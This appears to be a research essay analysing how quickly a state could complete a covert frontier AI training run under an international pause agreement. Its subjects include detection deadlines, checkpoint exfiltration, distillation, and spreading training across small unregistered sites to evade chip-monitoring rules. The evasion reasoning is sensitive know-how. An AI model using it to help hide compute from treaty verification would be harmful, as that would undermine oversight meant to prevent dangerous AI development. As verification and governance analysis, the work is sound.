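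These stocks are smaller than what the largest developers may use, except at the very top of the AI Futures Project's range. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that, if trends hold, the largest training run around 2027 could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to Plan A, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the AI Futures Project thinks a violator with 1.5% of the world's chips hidden would take more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

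A covert project would need a decade to develop AI powerful enough to overtake everyone else, but 500,000 chips could finish the reference run, a single run of fixed size, in less than six days. How long the partners have depends on which of these they need to prevent.

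## When it is too late to stop a violator

A finished model gives a state no advantage until the state uses it, so the deadline need not be the end of the training run. It could fall at any of four points:

- The training run ends.
- The weights leave the site. "Weights" is the usual name for a trained model's parameters.
- The violator deploys the model at scale, running enough copies to matter to its economy, armed forces or research.
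- The violator gains a lasting strategic lead, which its rivals can no longer close or offset.

The times below run from the first day of training and again assume that the partners need 60 days to respond.

### From the end of training to deployment

If the deadline is the end of the run, the partners can stop the run on 100,000 chips only if they detect the preparation. To stop the run on 10,000 chips, they must see the first sign by day 229. Until training ends, they have a clear target, because disabling the chips stops it.

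Copies of the weights are much harder to stop. A model the size of Llama 3 405B, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up about 810 gigabytes. That fits on a drive the size of a phone, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection could transmit it in under two hours. In *Introducing Plan A*, licensed data centres would protect against this with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and with guards who search people for USB drives. These safeguards would not apply at a hidden site, where the violator controls what leaves.

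A violator can also copy the weights elsewhere before the run ends. Training runs save checkpoints so that they can restart after a breakdown, and each checkpoint contains a complete set of weights. On 100,000 chips, the reference run would pass the total computation used to train GPT-4 after six days and Llama 3 405B after eleven. On 10,000 chips, reaching those totals would take 61 and 110 days.

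A copy saved at that point would be somewhat worse than a model designed for the smaller amount of computation, because it would be too large for the amount of text it had been trained on. It would also not have gone through the final phase of training, in which developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model, which improves it noticeably. A violator that feared a raid could run this phase early on a saved copy.

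A bigger weakness of an early copy is that it has been through only part of training. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, which is how it learns to solve science problems and write code. A copy saved during pretraining has had no reinforcement learning.

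The violator could do some of that work elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to another model, which is often called distillation. Training a 405-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 10^22 FLOP, or seven hours on 1,000 H100s. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can fully replace large-scale reinforcement learning. Still, a violator with a saved copy and a small second site might end up with a useful model even if the partners shut down the main site halfway through the run.

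Developers usually deploy a model some time after training ends. To match spending with models, Denain and Wu assume a developer releases a model about a quarter after paying for the computation. Adding 90 days to the reference runs puts deployment at day 119 or day 379. A violator could deploy sooner, since it has no product to prepare and already has the chips. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so 100,000 H100s at 10% utilisation could produce around 12 million tokens per second with the 405-billion-parameter model. If each copy needed 50 tokens per second, the chips could run about 250,000 copies.

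Some uses need far fewer copies. Lohn (2026) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the leading models were starting to provide a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. A few hundred copies searching for software vulnerabilities could do serious damage without looking like a large-scale deployment.

A violator may also never deploy the model openly. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that if AI systems doing AI research could produce extremely powerful successors within a few months, developers might want to keep the work secret. It also lists reasons secrecy might fail, including leaks by employees and the need for customers' interactions as training data. Partners who waited for signs of wide use could therefore act too late. Acting after training ends still has some value, because a violator that loses its chips can run only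 a few copies of the model it has kept.

### One run or a whole research programme

All of these dates are for a violator that needs only one run, which works the first time. Frontier developers use most of their research computation on work before a final run, including failed runs. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research and development (R&D) computation at three companies. The last two columns below show how long the reference case would take if a violator had the same ratio and did all of this work on its hidden chips.

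| Developer and period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 301 days | 8.3 years |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 235 days | 6.4 years |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 128 days | 3.5 years |

These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so OpenAI's whole programme probably took less than ten times the FLOP of its final runs. This matters little for calendar time, because chips sitting idle between experiments are as unavailable as chips in use. Dividing the length of the final run by its share of spending therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how long the whole programme would take.

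This estimate is probably too long for a violator, though, because the R&D budgets paid for several models and for basic research that may only help later ones. The violator could also run small experiments legally, since even Meta's small experiments for Llama 3 would have been legal, and could learn from other developers which ideas work. Denain and Wu looked for signs that companies behind the frontier save on experiments by learning from others, and the evidence is mixed. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's share would also be about 12% without its video model Hailuo, whose cost is very uncertain.

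A covert project would also have no customers to serve. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computation in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A violator with the same number of chips could therefore do at most about one and a half times as much research as Anthropic.

Reinforcement learning would make even the final run longer than the formula suggests, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. If a fifth of the reference run's operations went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest ran at 40%, the run would take 46 days instead of 29 on 100,000 chips, and 463 days instead of 289 on 10,000 chips.

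I would not rely on the longest figures in the table. But if the owner of the larger stock had to do even half of OpenAI's proportion of research in secret, the partners would have about five months instead of one.

### Why a covert project might take a decade

Even if a violator completes a whole covert research programme, its model may be worse than what everyone else has by then. The AI Futures Project used this point in July 2026 to argue that a covert project would progress slowly under Plan A. In its scenario, about 100 million of the 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI R&D, 200 times the covert project's 500,000. The open projects could therefore do ten years of the covert project's work in 18 days.

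Plan A is designed to keep it that way. The AI Futures Project wants progress during the agreement to come mostly from more chips rather than better algorithms, because a covert project could copy a published algorithm but would still need its own data centre. This is the reasoning behind the estimate of more than a decade.

The argument is about relative progress, so it is weaker during a pause. In absolute terms, 500,000 chips running for ten years at 40% utilisation would perform about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, enough for more than 600 reference runs.

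A member of the AI Futures Project made a similar concession when a critic proposed destroying the chip industry instead. He replied that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives little advantage under Plan A but might give an advantage under a complete halt. He imagined a covert project that by 2040 had made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and was a few years from automating AI research. He didn't think the outcome was obvious in that case.

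The critic thought a covert project would struggle even then, because most of its chips would break after about five years, spies would probably find it, and if it used its AI to build robots, more chips and drones, the construction would be visible. The last point seems the strongest to me, because a state that wants to dominate others eventually needs things that satellites can see. The five-year estimate for chips may be too pessimistic. If every chip or memory fault destroyed a chip, a project with the fault rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run would lose about a third of its chips in five years, although older chips may fail more often. Still, chip failures weaken the idea that 10,000 chips could support an eight-year research programme.

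The 200-to-1 ratio also compares the violator with all the open projects combined. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to frontier AI now, and several developers share the part that does. The gap between a covert project and any single developer would therefore be smaller. One member of the Plan A team still estimates a risk of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the agreement or is on course to do so.

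### What could make it faster

The slow estimate assumes that the violator has to do most of its own research with its own chips. With leaked algorithms, it would need to do less of that research. Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers also produced their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less computation.

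Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing capacity probably can't close the gap. Even if they learned of every innovation immediately, a new training run would take them perhaps three months, and the leaders would improve in the meantime. Catching up would be even harder for a covert project with a 200-fold disadvantage. During a pause, however, the violator can catch up, and the outcome in Gan's model depends on how long that takes.

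A more extreme risk is that someone publishes a much more efficient algorithm. One commenter on Plan A expects researchers to discover a method that makes AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware, and faults the plan for not restricting the spread of such ideas. If such a method were published, the 200-to-1 ratio would no longer protect anyone. The likelihood of this depends on the pace of algorithmic progress, which Plan A tries to slow.

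A violator that stole a model would save even more time, because it wouldn't have to repeat the pretraining. Lohn argues that China's motives for stealing model weights, algorithms and the practical knowledge needed for training are growing, partly because US companies no longer offer all their best models to the public. A state may not need to steal a model, since it could keep one it trained legally before the agreement.

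A violator who starts from an existing model can pass a training limit within hours. A hidden stock of 10,000 chips would pass the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in seven hours, and 100,000 chips would pass it in 42 minutes. No plausible detection system would be fast enough to prevent this, though passing the limit doesn't necessarily give the violator an advantage.

A violator that can't steal weights could still train on the outputs of a better model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models for this purpose. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computation needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold. One of its better examples is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of the method,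 so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in this case. With a sixfold reduction, the reference run would take 5 days on 100,000 chips and 48 days on 10,000. The resulting model might do less well elsewhere than on benchmarks, and the violator would probably still need to do its own reinforcement learning.

The most serious objection to the decade is that AI systems could do the research. The research group Forethought argues that once AI can fully automate AI R&D, better software could plausibly make progress faster and faster, even if the amount of hardware stayed the same. If so, a violator could speed up without adding to its hidden hardware.

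Anthropic was already developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP's (2026) report on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That acceleration is very far from explosive. Outsiders can't easily judge how much further it could go, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found most informative.

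Epoch AI points out that automated research may favour whoever has the most chips, because they can run more copies of the best models. This would leave a covert project further behind in an open race, but it might not under a pause, since the agreement would stop the other parties from using their copies to build something better. A violator that stole one of the expert-level models at which Plan A pauses could build on it and use copies of it to do the research. I think the estimate of more than a decade is reasonable if the model weights stay secure, but much too long if a violator steals them.

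### The time each deadline leaves

The table shows when each deadline falls and the latest day a first sign can appear and still leave 60 days to respond. It assumes that a copy from halfway through the run is worth taking, that deployment comes 90 days after the run ends, and that the research programme has OpenAI's ratio. For the programme, day 0 is the start of the first hidden experiment.

| Deadline | 100,000 chips | Latest first sign | 10,000 chips | Latest first sign |
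|---|---|---|---|---|
| A useful half-trained copy leaves the site | Day 14 | Before training | Day 145 | Day 85 |
| The run ends | Day 29 | Before training | Day 289 | Day 229 |
| Deployment at scale | Day 119 | Day 59 | Day 379 | Day 319 |
| The whole research programme ends | Day 301 | Day 241 | 8.3 years | 8.1 years |
| Lasting strategic lead (under Plan A) | More than a decade | Two months earlier | More than a decade | Two months earlier |

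Which row applies depends mainly on whether the other parties keep advancing during the agreement. If they do, as in the earlier years of Plan A, one covert run of 10^26 FLOP changes little, and the partners have years to find the project. If everyone has stopped at a level that a single run could exceed, the first two rows apply.

The early rows also apply if the partners fear losing control of a powerful AI more than they fear a rival's lead. An unsafe system can be dangerous as soon as someone runs it, even if its owner never gains from it. The MIRI researchers proposed their treaty for this reason, and under such a treaty a deadline for stopping a violator later than the end of the training run would make little sense.

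## Fewer chips for longer, or more chips for less time

A violator able to hide 100,000 chips could train on only 10,000 and keep the rest switched off, or never divert them. The smaller site would be harder to notice, but it would have to stay hidden for ten times as long. Whether this lowers the violator's risk depends on how fast the detection rate rises with the number of chips.

### Expected detections over a run

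Suppose the detection rate for a site with N chips is:

h = k × N^a

The constant k reflects how good the partners are at finding hidden sites, and the exponent a describes how much more visible a larger site is. If a is 1, doubling the number of chips doubles the detection rate. If a is 0.5, it raises the rate by about 40%, and if a is 2, it quadruples the rate.

The training-time formula fixes the product of chips and time. For the reference run, N × T is always about 2.9 million chip-days. The expected number of detections, if the run continues to its end, is the detection rate times the training time:

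h × T = k × N^a × T = k × (N × T) × N^(a−1)

The violator's choice of N affects only the last factor, N^(a−1).

If a is below 1, a larger stock of chips is safer for the covert project. With a = 0.5, ten times as many chips raise the detection rate about threefold but cut the training time tenfold, so the expected number of detections falls by about two thirds. a could be below 1 if most leaks come from the people who run the project, since a project with ten times the chips doesn't need ten times as many managers and senior engineers.

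If a equals 1, the number of chips doesn't affect the expected number of detections. The larger site is ten times as likely to be detected on any given day, but it has to stay hidden for only a tenth as many days. This would be true if every chip, or every technician looking after a fixed number of chips, added the same small chance of detection.

If the exponent a is above 1, training slowly on fewer chips is safer. A small site might pass for an ordinary warehouse, while one ten times larger needs its own substation. The exponent depends on how visible sites of each size are, and it probably varies with site size.

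### Why response time favours short runs

If the deadline is the end of the run, and nobody notices the preparation, the earlier formula for timely detection gives the chance of stopping the violator as:

1 − e^(−h × (T − L))

The chance is zero when T is no longer than L.

In this example, a = 1, the expected number of detections over the run is two, and the response time is 30 days, half the 60 days in the earlier examples. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates. The run on 10,000 chips lasts 289 days, and the partners can stop it only if they detect it in the first 259, which has a probability of about 83%. The run on 100,000 chips has the same expected number of detections but lasts only 29 days, so it always finishes before the partners can stop it.

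The next table extends the example to other stocks and exponents. It keeps the 30-day response and sets k so that the run on 10,000 chips always has two expected detections.

| Chips | Training time | Chance of being stopped, a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 723 days | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 32,000 | 90 days | 53% | 74% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |

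A 30-day response uses up a tenth of the 289-day run, a third of the 90-day run and all of the 29-day run. When a is 1 or less, the violator should therefore use as many chips as it can.

When a is above 1, the risk is highest at a training time of a × L / (a − 1), which is 90 days for a = 1.5. A violator at that training time can reduce its risk by training more slowly or by adding enough chips to finish within the response time. A violator might therefore choose a large site even if large sites are much easier to find than small ones.

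Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that a long run gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time, while a fast one needs more hardware, money and sites. He expects at least some violators, including those training the most capable models, to choose long runs. That seems right for a violator short of chips, but he leaves out response time, which favours a short run for any violator that can hide enough chips.

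Against the fastest runs, the partners therefore gain more from responding faster than from improving detection. With a = 1, cutting the response time from 30 days to 15 would raise the chance of stopping the 29-day run from zero to about 62%.

### What detection before training changes

A violator with ten times as many chips trains in a tenth of the time, but its preparation probably takes at least as long, because it has to divert ten times as many chips and find a site with ten times the power. The shorter run does not make up for the added risk of detection during preparation.

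Suppose that preparation takes 180 days, as before, and produces 0.2 expected detections for every 10,000 chips, or 0.2 for the smaller stock and 2 for the larger one. Nearly all of these detections would come early enough, because even for the fast run a detection by day 179 leaves 30 days to respond. With a = 1 and the other illustrative inputs unchanged, the partners would stop either run with a probability of about 86%, compared with 83% for the slow run and zero for the fast run without any detection during preparation. If preparation were any easier to detect, the larger stock would become the riskier choice.

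This is a strong argument for watching the supply of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because several sites can work together as one. It proposes first locating existing chips, through declarations and inspections or at the factories, then monitoring them with cameras or with devices on the chips that report their location.

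A state reveals much less while preparing if it set chips aside before anyone counted them. If it also has a suitable site already, the chance of stopping its fast run falls back towards zero.

### How far more chips can shorten a run

A violator can't shorten a run indefinitely by adding chips, because the training steps have to happen one after another.

DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That makes about 235,000 steps. If the reference run trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 41 trillion tokens with batches of the same size, it would need about 650,000 steps. On 100,000 chips, each step would take about four seconds, and each chip's share of the batch would be about 630 tokens, roughly a page of text. On 500,000 chips,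 each chip's share would be a few sentences, and each step would have to finish in less than a second.

The chips also have to combine their results at every step, and adding chips doesn't make this faster. If each step took at least one second, the 650,000 steps would take at least seven and a half days, however many chips the violator had.

Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. The error on one batch is an estimate of the model's error on text in general, and a larger batch makes the estimate less noisy. Once the noise is small, doubling the batch hardly improves each step, so the run needs almost as many steps as before and nearly twice the computation.

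Larger training runs can use more chips because each step contains more work. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt network of 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Its roughly 3.7 million chips could do 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. By simple division, this network would finish the reference run in under five hours. Each of the 650,000 steps would then have 0.026 seconds, only slightly more than the roughly 0.024 seconds light takes to travel 4,800 km through fibre.

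These limits would not prevent a 29-day run on 100,000 chips. Grok 3's training run was larger and appears to have used slightly more chips. The limits do rule out finishing the reference run in a few hours, and probably in a day or two, but that doesn't help partners that need a month to respond.

### How long a run is worth continuing

At the other extreme, a violator could train on very few chips for years. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argues that a developer who starts later with better technology may overtake a very long run. The 8.6-month limit mentioned earlier is based on this argument.

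Estimates of the best length have changed several times, depending on which improvements count and how fast they are.

| Estimate | What improves | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Chips | 3.6 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, corrected in 2023 | Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Chips and algorithms, at newer rates | 8.6 months |
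| Sevilla and colleagues, added in May 2026 | Chips, algorithms and budgets, with new chips joining during the run | 10.2 months |
| Rahman, 2026 | Chips, algorithms and budgets, all slowed by a treaty | 740 days |

The 2022 calculation assumed that algorithms improve about 1.7-fold a year, a rate taken from image recognition. Sevilla and colleagues called this rate their biggest uncertainty and suspected it was too low. The 2025 update used a threefold improvement a year, based on language models. It also left out growing budgets, because Epoch AI thinks developers can now add newly bought chips to a run already under way, which gives them less reason to wait for more money. The May 2026 calculation explicitly includes adding chips during a run but still uses the 2022 growth rates.

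A covert project can exceed the limit more easily than a commercial developer, which loses attention and market share if it releases late.

A treaty would weaken the limit further. Rahman assumes that under the MIRI draft, chips would improve by 6% a year and algorithms by 50%, while spending would grow by 3%. At these rates, the best length for a training run rises from about four and a half months under current growth to 740 days, long enough for about 3,900 H100s at one site to complete the reference run. By slowing research, an agreement therefore makes a patient violator with few chips more dangerous, because nobody is likely to overtake it, but it also gives the partners two years to find the site.

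### Splitting a run among many small sites

A violator could also spread its chips over many sites, each small enough to escape registration, and connect them through the ordinary internet. This used to be unworkable because the sites had to exchange results after every training step. Over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI calculates that the whole run would take 5,000 years.

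Newer methods greatly reduce this traffic. In DiLoCo (2023), each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites average their changes, with a small loss of quality. Sites can also send only the largest changes and round them heavily. Pipeline parallelism instead divides the model among the sites, so no site needs enough memory for all of it.

The largest completed run of this kind by total computation appears to be Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Volunteers who could join or leave at any time trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, compressing the data they exchanged more than 146-fold. About 20 participants each used eight Nvidia B200 chips (Import AI, *ImportAI 449*, 2026). The model was broadly comparable to Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, which was trained on nearly twice as much text.

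Rahman puts the run's total at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the MIRI limit and roughly one two-hundredth of the reference run. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that a larger model, with 100 billion parameters, was trained across 48 separate A100s, an older Nvidia chip, at about 65% of data-centre speed. That run was only a demonstration and stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens.

Even home computers can take part in training. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips. The network was 63% as efficient as a central H100 cluster and kept running even though machines left 607 times.

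Epoch AI found that the largest such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If growth continued at that pace from Covenant-72B, the largest run would reach 10^26 FLOP around the end of 2027. Epoch AI doubts that volunteer projects can gather enough computing capacity for frontier training this decade, but a state with a hidden stock of chips wouldn't need volunteers.

#### MIRI's simulation

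Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to test whether a violator could evade MIRI's draft treaty this way. Each site has a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection and at most 16 H100-equivalents, the largest cluster the draft leaves unregistered. The violator has 740 days. The last column below gives the size of an efficient single-site run that would produce an equally good model.

| Total FLOP | Sites | Hardware cost | Equally good efficient run |
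|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

A violator needs only two sites to break the MIRI limit. The reference run, however, takes about 75,000 H100s for two years, almost 20 times as many as a single site would need. The product of chips and time is therefore no longer fixed when a violator splits a run this finely. Small sites also limit the size of the model, so the violator has to train a fairly small one on far more text than is efficient. The resulting model is only as good as one from an efficient run with about as much computation as GPT-4's.

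The figures for the largest runs are uncertain because Rahman extrapolates the efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of the model to runs with up to 250 times as many. Covenant-72B was a useful check at a smaller scale, and it compressed its traffic so well that Rahman raised the simulator's default compression from 16-fold to 150-fold.

The simulation also exposed a gap in the draft treaty, which defined registrable clusters by computing speed. A site with fifty A100s stays just below the registration threshold but has 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory, about three times as much as sixteen H100s. More memory per site allows a larger model and a more efficient training run.

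MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, equal to sixteen H100s. In the version MIRI published in April, the limit nearly doubles the violator's cost and requires five times as many sites, or nodes. Rahman's full report in May kept the fivefold increase but lowered the extra cost to roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The limit seems to have little effect on the reference run, because the cheapest arrangement for 10^26 FLOP already uses sixteen H100s per site.

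#### What the partners could detect

Small sites are hard to recognise from outside. Rahman estimates that each could manage with less than 40 megabits per second, below the average American home's upload speed, and could disguise the pattern of its traffic. Slowing connections to 10 megabits per second would raise the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But governments can't inspect every broadband connection, and a cheating state can give its own sites whatever connections they need.

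The number of sites is the violator's main weakness. Someone has to buy, install and repair the equipment at each one, and Rahman argues that the opportunities for exposure grow in proportion to the number of sites. If each of the 4,706 sites had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being exposed each year, the partners would find the first after about 11 weeks on average, leaving them more than 20 months to respond.

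Finding one site doesn't stop the run, however. Its owner could deny that it belonged to a network, and the other sites could continue without it. Google DeepMind (2026) has developed a version of DiLoCo that works at internet speeds and can combine different generations of chips in one run. Rahman notes that it also tolerates the loss of sites, so he recommends inspecting suspected sites simultaneously. The partners would have to trace much of the network first, so they would take longer to respond than they would with a single building.

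MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret, given whistleblowers, inspections and the initial chip count. This argument is more convincing for a company than for a government. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against non-state violators but of low effectiveness against states. He gives chip registries, the memory limit and short-notice inspections a medium rating against states.

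#### A few medium-sized sites

A state would probably not need thousands of sites. It could divide its chips among eight, for example, and lose much less efficiency. The combined detection rate of n equal sites, using the earlier formula, is k × N^a × n^(1−a). Splitting therefore lowers the detection rate only if a is above 1, meaning that a site's detection rate grows faster than its size.

Epoch AI cites experiments in which splitting training across eight sites instead of one had the same effect as reducing the computation by a factor of 1.5. A loss of that size would lengthen the run on 10,000 chips from 289 days to 434, though the loss may be smaller for large models. With a = 1.5 and the earlier illustrative inputs, the chance of stopping the run would fall from 83% to about 63%. With a = 1, it would rise to about 94%, because the violator would gain nothing from the smaller sites and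 would have to hide them for longer.

Splitting the larger stock of chips across sites would be a mistake for a violator whose partners need 30 days to respond. Its run would take 43 days instead of 29, so the partners could still respond in time if they saw a first sign of it within the first 13 days. The violator could avoid much of the delay by linking the sites with fast private cables, but these would make the network easier to trace.

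## How better algorithms shorten a covert run

The reference run takes 289 days on 10,000 chips because it needs 10^26 operations. Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. So the later a violator starts, the less time it needs to reach a given level of capability on the same chips.

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Researchers measure a gain by calculating how much computation older methods would have needed to match a new model's performance. If the new model took 10^25 FLOP and older methods would have taken 6 × 10^25, efficiency has risen sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the name is a little misleading, because the gain also includes the effect of better training data, which may explain most of it.

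### Measured rates of progress

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They first had to compare models that had mostly taken different tests. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and placed models and tests on a single scale, on which a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. They then related capability to training computation:

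capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

The slope k describes how much a developer gains from more computation with unchanged methods, and b describes the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models in each family share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer with the old methods would have had to multiply its computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, to match one year of that improvement.

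The weak point is k because it is estimated from only twelve models. The two older Llama families imply gains of fourfold and fivefold a year, and the newest implies twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the older standard figure of threefold a year. Its data ended in 2023 and covered only pretraining, so the figure excludes gains from reinforcement learning. Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers, has since raised his best guess to about tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

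Progress could be even faster for a violator that only wants to match an existing model. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft treaty, calls this catch-up progress. For each of several capability levels, he looked at how quickly the smallest training run that reached it shrank between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Followers can train on the outputs of the first model to reach a level, and they already know the level is reachable.

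The rates for individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, which one critic took as a sign that the method was unreliable. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number. His overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. But even the critic thought threefold was too low for catch-up. When asked for a forecast, he expected the computation needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in the following year.

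### What Anthropic disclosed

All these estimates depend on outsiders' guesses about how much computation companies use, but Anthropic published some information of its own in December 2026. Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and the figure includes computation used for reinforcement learning.

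The reference run therefore uses more computation than the entire training of most models that a leading company released this year. A violator that completed it using Anthropic's methods could have a model close to the frontier. In early 2025, xAI used 3.5 times as much computation as the reference run to train Grok 3, a much weaker model.

凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's computation. If treaty partners worked out a violator's training time from public estimates that were three times too high, they would expect a 289-day run to last more than two years.

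*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an early reaction, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. He noted that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Those numbers are guesses, but the result happens to match the reference run.

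### How quickly the margin disappears

If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a run for a fixed capability that starts t years from now takes:

T(t) = T(0) / g^t

Suppose detection and response together take 180 days. The run on 10,000 chips initially lasts 289 days, which leaves the partners a margin of 109 days. The margin reaches zero when T(t) falls to 180 days, after ln(289/180) / ln(g) years. That is about three months if algorithms improve sixfold a year and about five months if they improve threefold. The table assumes that 10^26 FLOP is initially enough for the dangerous capability, and that the violator benefits from every improvement immediately.

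| Gain per year | Source of the rate | Run starting after one year | Run starting after two years | Margin gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Rahman's assumption under a treaty | 193 days | 129 days | 14 months |
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 96 days | 32 days | 5 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 48 days | 8 days | 3 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 29 days | 3 days | 2.5 months |
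| 20-fold | Scher | 14 days | 17 hours | 2 months |

Whether algorithmic progress is threefold or twentyfold makes only a three-month difference to when the margin runs out. Slowing progress to 1.5-fold would delay that point much more. On 100,000 chips, there is no margin even before algorithms improve, because the run takes 29 days.

How long the margin lasts depends as much on the computation needed today as on how fast algorithms improve. If the dangerous capability needs 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, the run on 10,000 chips would now take 7.9 years, and the margin would last about 19 months if algorithms improved sixfold a year. Each tenfold increase in the computation needed gives the partners another 15 months at that rate, or another 25 months if algorithms improve threefold a year.

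Better algorithms also give a violator a reason to delay training. It could leave its hidden chips switched off for a year and then train for 48 days, finishing on day 413 instead of day 289. The partners would then have 48 days of power use and heat to notice instead of 289. Finishing four months later matters little to the violator under a pause, because nobody else is advancing.

To ensure that every covert run takes more than 180 days, the partners would initially have to keep the hidden stock below about 16,000 chips. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, that limit would fall to 2,700 chips after one year and 450 after two.

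### Whether the violator gets the improvements

For much of AI's history, anyone could read about the important advances. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its competitors built on it. Companies now publish less. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. If Anthropic is right, some useful methods have stayed inside one company for at least a while.

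Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured what a developer could gain from public methods alone. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared results on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold.

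If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. At that rate, the margin in the example would last nine months. A violator can download public data before anyone suspects a violation, but the leading companies also spend billions of dollars on data they don't share, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A covert project would have to build or steal similar data.

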